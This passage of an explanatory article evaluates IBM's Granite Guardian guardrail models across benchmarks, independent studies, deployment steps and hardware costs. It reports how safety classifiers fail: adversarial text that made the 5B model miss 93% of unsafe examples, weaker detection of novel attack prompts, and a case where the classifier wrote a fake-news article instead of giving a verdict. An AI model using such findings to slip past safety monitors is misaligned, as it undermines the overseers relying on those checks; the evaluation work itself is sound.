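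A fairer baseline is Granite 4.1 8B, the general language model that IBM used to make Guardian 4.1. With instructions alone, it scored 0.569 on IFEval, so Guardian training added about 0.28, which is still a large gain.

The gain is smaller on InfoBench, which breaks an instruction into yes-or-no questions. For a request to list top places to visit in the United States, the questions include whether the text is a list and whether the places are in the country. Measured against human labels, Guardian 4.1 scored 0.706 and the general model scored 0.602. These questions are often closer to what a business would want to check than whether a response ends with "complaint", which an ordinary program can check perfectly.

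The tests cover formatting and fairly plain requirements, not a bank's policy on investment advice, so they support a narrower claim than IBM Research's conclusion that the model has learned to apply "arbitrary user-specified criteria". IBM also does not say in the card whether the training data included requirements like those in IFEval.

### What thinking mode adds

Thinking mode barely changes accuracy, and the changes are mostly declines. Across both versions, only the groundedness average rises, by 0.004. The score for tool-call checking falls by 0.03 in version 3.3 and by 0.01 in 4.1. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, version 4.1's F1 drops from 0.78 to 0.74.

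### Choosing the best of several answers

IBM also tested Guardian 4.1 as a reward model for best-of-N selection. In this method, a language model writes several answers to the same question, the reward model scores each one, and the system keeps the answer with the highest score. This can improve the final answer without changing the model that writes it.

The test uses six tasks from a benchmark called JETTS, covering mathematics, programming and following instructions. All have answers that a program can check.

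| Selector | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Perfect selector | 81.54 |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 8B | 70.29 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 68.67 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 68.62 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 68.22 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 67.99 |

The perfect selector, which IBM calls an oracle, always picks the best answer available, but it scores below 100 because sometimes none of the answers is right. Granite Guardian beat a model almost nine times its size but scored 11 points below the perfect selector. The gap was widest on the MATH set of mathematics problems, where Granite Guardian scored 50.79 and the perfect selector 68.35. On roughly one problem in six, Granite Guardian chose a wrong answer when a correct one was available.

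IBM's table shows that Granite Guardian is slightly better than the other selectors at choosing an answer. The table has no score for choosing at random, so it doesn't show how much any of the selectors helps.

IBM's product page, *Granite*, puts these results directly below a claim that Guardian outperforms similar models at detecting jailbreaks, profanity and hallucinations. JETTS doesn't measure any of those, so a customer could easily mistake a table about mathematics and code for proof that the model is good at spotting abuse.

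### The leaderboard claim

IBM's documentation claims that, as of October 2, 2025, Granite Guardian had been in the top three of the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard "since its inception". Version 4.1 was released after that date.

For version 3.3, a place in the top three is plausible. Bespoke Labs, which makes the 7B version of MiniCheck, reports that its model led the leaderboard with 77.4%. Version 3.3 scored 76.5% with thinking and 76.1% without. The claim is unlikely to be true of the earlier versions. IBM's own figures are 70.9% for version 3.1 and 66.5% for 3.2, both below the 71.8% that Bespoke Labs gives for HHEM 2.1, a similar detector from Vectara. With MiniCheck also ahead, 3.1 could have been third at best. Large general models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 also have strong results on LLM-AggreFact, which makes third place less likely still. IBM may have meant only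 the time since it entered version 3.3, in which case the wording is misleading but the rank could be right.

A small difference in rank may matter less than the licence and the cost. Bespoke Labs released MiniCheck for non-commercial use, while a company can use Granite Guardian in its products without paying. According to LLM-AggreFact, checking its whole benchmark costs up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model on one's own hardware. Those prices are old, but a fact-checker may have to run once for every sentence of an answer, so small models still have an advantage.

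### Limits that IBM states

IBM trained and tested Granite Guardian only in English, so the scores above are not evidence of how well it works in Spanish or Hindi, even if the underlying language model can read those languages.

The model also cannot determine who wrote a text or why, as Padhi and colleagues acknowledge. The same question about how to use a taser could come from a security guard in training or from someone planning an assault. A developer can add some of this information to the criterion, for example by stating that all users are licensed guards, but the model cannot verify it.

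IBM recommends the 8B models for monitoring, evaluation and spot checks, where moderate cost and delay are acceptable. HAP-38M is faster but detects only hate, abuse and profanity, so the family has no comparably fast model for detecting jailbreaks or unsupported claims.

The technical report and the model cards for 3.3 and 4.1 give no separate scores for context relevance, answer relevance, social bias or profanity. Padhi and colleagues explain that they concentrated on general harm and groundedness because the field had not yet settled on standard tests for the rest. IBM advises developers to test custom criteria, and anyone relying on one of these four ready-made criteria should test it first too, using a few hundred hand-labeled examples from their own application.

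## How has it performed and spread outside IBM?

In tests outside IBM, Granite Guardian has been one of the better open guardrail models at detecting harmful prompts, though its results vary widely with the version and the kind of text. The models are free and easy to obtain, but it is hard to tell from the few published download figures how many organisations rely on them.

### GuardBench

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built GuardBench, a collection of 40 safety datasets, and published it in November 2024. A public leaderboard followed in 2025. IBM Research announced in *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* that Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places.

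The leaderboard combines six F1 scores: one for English prompts, one for English responses, and one each for prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish. The table averages the four non-English scores into one column.

| Rank | Model | Overall | English prompts | English responses | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.864 | 0.901 | 0.862 | 0.855 |
| 2 | Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 0.855 | 0.904 | 0.843 | 0.846 |
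| 3 | Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 0.848 | 0.880 | 0.855 | 0.838 |
| 4 | Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.843 | 0.873 | 0.855 | 0.833 |
| 5 | Aegis Defensive (Nvidia) | 0.822 | 0.850 | 0.787 | 0.824 |
| 9 | Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 0.783 | 0.825 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| 11 | MD-Judge (OpenSafetyLab) | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.859 | 0.685 |

Granite Guardian does surprisingly well in other languages, given that IBM trained it only on English. The 3.1 8B model loses about five points when the prompts are not in English, while MD-Judge loses about 18. IBM Research credits the multilingual Granite model that Granite Guardian is built on. The smallest model from the first release, 3.0 2B, loses more than the 8B model, dropping from 0.856 to 0.774. All four languages tested are major European ones, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the models would work in Hindi or Swahili.

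Four of the six scores come from languages other than English, so the ranking understates some rivals' results in English. MD-Judge ranks eleventh overall but would rank fifth on English alone. Granite Guardian models would still hold the top four places, with a smaller lead.

IBM's six places on the GuardBench leaderboard mean less now than they did in 2025. The leaderboard lists only 15 models, none newer than Granite Guardian 3.2. It omits Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Llama Guard 4, as well as IBM's own versions 3.3 and 4.1. Most of GuardBench's datasets also predate the benchmark, so any guardrail maker could have trained on them.

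GuardBench tests only whether models can classify a text as safe or unsafe. IBM Research introduces it as a measure of how well models detect "harmful and hallucinated content", but it does not test whether they detect hallucinations. A high score is therefore no evidence that Granite Guardian can detect whether an answer matches its source.

### Familiar and new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. The table shows the percentage of prompts that six of the models classified correctly.

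| Model | All prompts | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 55.5% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the best overall score but lost 57 points on the new prompts. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost 6.5 points, the smallest drop in the study. Young therefore suggests that Granite Guardian may be a better choice where new kinds of attack are likely.

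That recommendation relies too heavily on the size of the drop. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's score had little room to drop, since it was right on only 56% of the public prompts. On the new prompts, version 3.3 8B got about four fewer right out of 145, well within the margin of error of 8.2 percentage points that Young gives for that set. It scored 29 points higher on the public prompts, so it is clearly the better choice of the two.

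The new set also has a smaller share of harmless prompts, ten of 145 compared with more than a third of the public set. A model that rarely flags anything will score worse on the new set even if its ability to detect harm stays the same. This probably explains much of the drop for Llama Guard 3 8B, which caught 22% of harmful prompts overall. It cannot explain the drop for Qwen3Guard, which caught 82%. Qwen3Guard's makers may have trained it on some of the public prompts, but Young acknowledges that the results cannot prove this.

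Some of the labels are also disputable. In one prompt, a customer requests a late refund because their grandmother has died. In another, a user asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. Young groups the first with social engineering and the second with borderline cases. A shop might want its chatbot to resist the refund request, but neither message is harmful in the ordinary sense. A model that does not flag them may be applying its own definition of harm correctly.

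Version 3.2 5B also answered the user instead of giving a verdict in 11.1% of its responses. When asked for an example of fake news for a journalism class, it wrote an article claiming that coffee makes people immortal. Young suggests that the model was reverting to its earlier training as a chat assistant. The study does not report this behaviour for 3.3 8B.

Unreadable replies may account for much of the 5B model's low score. It correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and, according to Young's error analysis, passed only 12.5% as safe. The scoring software presumably could not read the remaining replies as "yes" or "no". An application needs a rule for such replies, such as running the check again or blocking the message.

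Young also tried version 3.3 8B with seven prompt templates, most of them designed for other companies' models. Its accuracy stayed between 81.1% and 82.3%, so this version seems less sensitive to the template's wording than IBM's warnings suggest.

### Industry rules

A bank or a school may need to block requests that a general safety test does not cover. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, since renamed GuardSet-X, from more than 150 real policies. They used language models to extract over 1,000 rules and write more than 100,000 examples that break or follow those rules. They then tested 19 guardrail models, including Granite Guardian 3B and 5B, whose sizes match those of version 3.2.

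The two Granite models had average F1 scores of 0.774 and 0.749. The table compares them with the best model from any other maker.

| Domain | Granite 3B | Granite 5B | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.904 | 0.850 | 0.865 (WildGuard) |
| Law | 0.802 | 0.668 | 0.764 (WildGuard) |
| Education | 0.800 | 0.758 | 0.779 (MDJudge 2) |
| Human resources, service companies | 0.801 | 0.846 | 0.804 (MDJudge 2) |
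| Cybersecurity | 0.850 | 0.877 | 0.891 (MDJudge 2) |
| Social media, messaging | 0.711 | 0.695 | 0.768 (LLM Guard) |
| EU AI Act | 0.679 | 0.633 | 0.640 (MDJudge 2) |
| Code generation | 0.638 | 0.640 | 0.635 (Aegis Defensive) |

Granite Guardian has performed well, especially in finance. On requests derived from a U.S. Treasury report on AI in financial services, the 3B model caught 90.5% of the malicious requests and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the harmless ones. The 5B model caught 77.4% but wrongly flagged 0.7%.

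These low false alarm rates are partly due to how the safe examples were made. For finance, Kang and colleagues asked a language model to write ordinary, legal financial requests. For social media, they slightly changed harmful posts to give them a harmless purpose while keeping the topic, which made the safe and harmful posts much harder to tell apart. On the Spotify examples, the 3B model wrongly flagged 37% of the safe texts and the 5B model 18%.

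The 3B model tends to flag more content, both harmful and harmless, which helps explain why it beat a larger model here but ranked below it on GuardBench. A developer could probably get some of the same effect from the 5B model by lowering its threshold.

The 3B model did worst on code generation, where it caught 55% of the violations. Kang and colleagues ran every guardrail in its default configuration, which for Granite Guardian probably means the general harm criterion. Many of the code examples contain a hidden security flaw, but most people would not consider a request for an ordinary-looking function harmful. The low score may therefore result more from a mismatch between IBM's definition of harm and the benchmark's rules than from the model misapplying that definition. Rerunning the test with each rule as a custom criterion would help separate the two explanations.

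Granite Guardian did much worse when the finance test included a chatbot's replies. On examples derived from an Alan Turing Institute report, the 3B model's recall fell from 84% for requests alone to 15% for conversations, and the 5B model's fell from 77% to 29%, while WildGuard's barely changed.

One possible reason is that Granite Guardian judged the reply, while the benchmark's label was based on the request. The replies came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and Kang and colleagues kept only cases where it did not refuse, so some of those replies may have been harmless. WildGuard gives separate verdicts on the request and the reply, which would fit this explanation. Developers who care about both should check each separately.

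When Kang and colleagues added text designed to fool guardrails, the 5B model missed an average of 93% of the unsafe examples it had previously caught, compared with 20% for WildGuard.

### A test of version 4.1

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, included the current version, Granite Guardian 4.1 8B, in its comparison *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. The firm partnered with Nvidia, which makes several of the competing models, but describes the analysis as independent. It tested Granite Guardian with and without thinking mode on 7,232 prompts from the public datasets WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest.

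Artificial Analysis tested most of the competing models, including Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, with their makers' own instructions or safety categories. For Granite Guardian, it wrote a single broad criterion covering violence, fraud, privacy abuse, jailbreaks and other harms, with exceptions for education, news and fiction. This is a fair use of a model designed for custom criteria, but the results depend on the wording of that criterion as well as on IBM's model.

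The overall score is the average of the F1 scores on the three datasets, so XSTest's 450 prompts count as much as ToxicChat's 5,083. About 7% of the ToxicChat messages are toxic, compared with 13% in IBM's selection, so the two sets of F1 scores are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis left the space for the chatbot's response empty, so its test covers only prompts.

GuardBench and the studies by Young and by Kang and colleagues also concentrate on safety. They do not test how well models check groundedness or tool calls. For those uses, developers have to rely mainly on IBM's own results.

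### Distribution and adoption

IBM distributes the models through Hugging Face and its watsonx platform. In 2025, IBM Research reported nearly 36,000 Hugging Face downloads for the three models at the top of GuardBench. That shows some interest, but downloads are a poor measure of use because one developer can download a model many times, and a company can download it once and use it for millions of messages.

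Other companies have made Granite Guardian easier to install. The Ollama (2026) command `ollama run granite4.1-guardian --think=false` starts version 4.1 on a user's own computer with thinking mode off. Nvidia's model catalogue includes version 3.0 8B. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library includes a wrapper that lets developers call version 4.1 without building its template themselves.

A listing in a catalogue or library shows that a model is available, but not that anyone runs it in production. IBM invites outsiders to look for flaws in its Granite models through a bug bounty on the security platform HackerOne.

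### One request, step by step

The wrapper's documentation, *GraniteGuardian*, describes how developers can pass documents or tool definitions to the model along with a text. Suppose an airline uses it to protect a chatbot, and a passenger asks whether a folding bicycle travels free.

1. **Check the question.** The airline's application sends the question to the library with the general harm criterion. The library fills in the template and runs Granite Guardian.
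2. **Pass or block.** The model returns "no", so the application continues. After a "yes", the application could refuse the request before the main model sees it.
3. **Write an answer.** The application fetches the baggage rules and gives them to the main model, which writes that folding bicycles travel free. The rules say that they cost €40.
4. **Check the answer.** The application sends this draft to the library with the groundedness criterion and the baggage rules. Granite Guardian returns "yes" because the draft contradicts the rules.
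5. **Decide what to do.** The library reports a violation. The application withholds the draft and asks the main model to try again, or transfers the passenger to a member of staff.

A chatbot that can also book luggage would need another check before each booking. For this check, the application would pass the booking tool's definition to the library.

### Delay and hardware

Artificial Analysis points out that an application can often check a prompt while the main model is already working, so the user may not notice the check. When checking an answer, the application may have to hold back the text until the check is finished.

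Suppose the main model shows its first words after half a second and takes four seconds to write a full answer. A groundedness check of that answer takes another 0.3 seconds. The passenger sees nothing until the check finishes, so the wait grows from half a second to 4.3 seconds. Checking one paragraph at a time would shorten the wait but require more checks. Thinking mode adds to the delay.

Granite Guardian's hardware requirements are moderate. Kang and colleagues report that the 3B and 5B models, like the other downloadable models they tested, each fit on a single Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation graphics card. Young used a more powerful data-centre card, the A100, and stored most parameters in two bytes each. At that precision, the parameters of an 8B model take up about 16 gigabytes, and running the model takes some additional memory. IBM also publishes quantized versions, which store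 the parameters less precisely to save memory.

The 5B model is another way to reduce costs. IBM Research reports that removing layers from the 8B model made it 1.4 times faster "without any loss in accuracy", so ten hours of work on a graphics card would take about seven. The accuracy claim is too generous, because the 5B model scores 1.6 points below 3.1 8B on GuardBench and IBM's own tests show a larger loss on groundedness. The 5B model may suit a developer who only needs to screen prompts, but the airline in the example would have good reason to pay for the 8B model.
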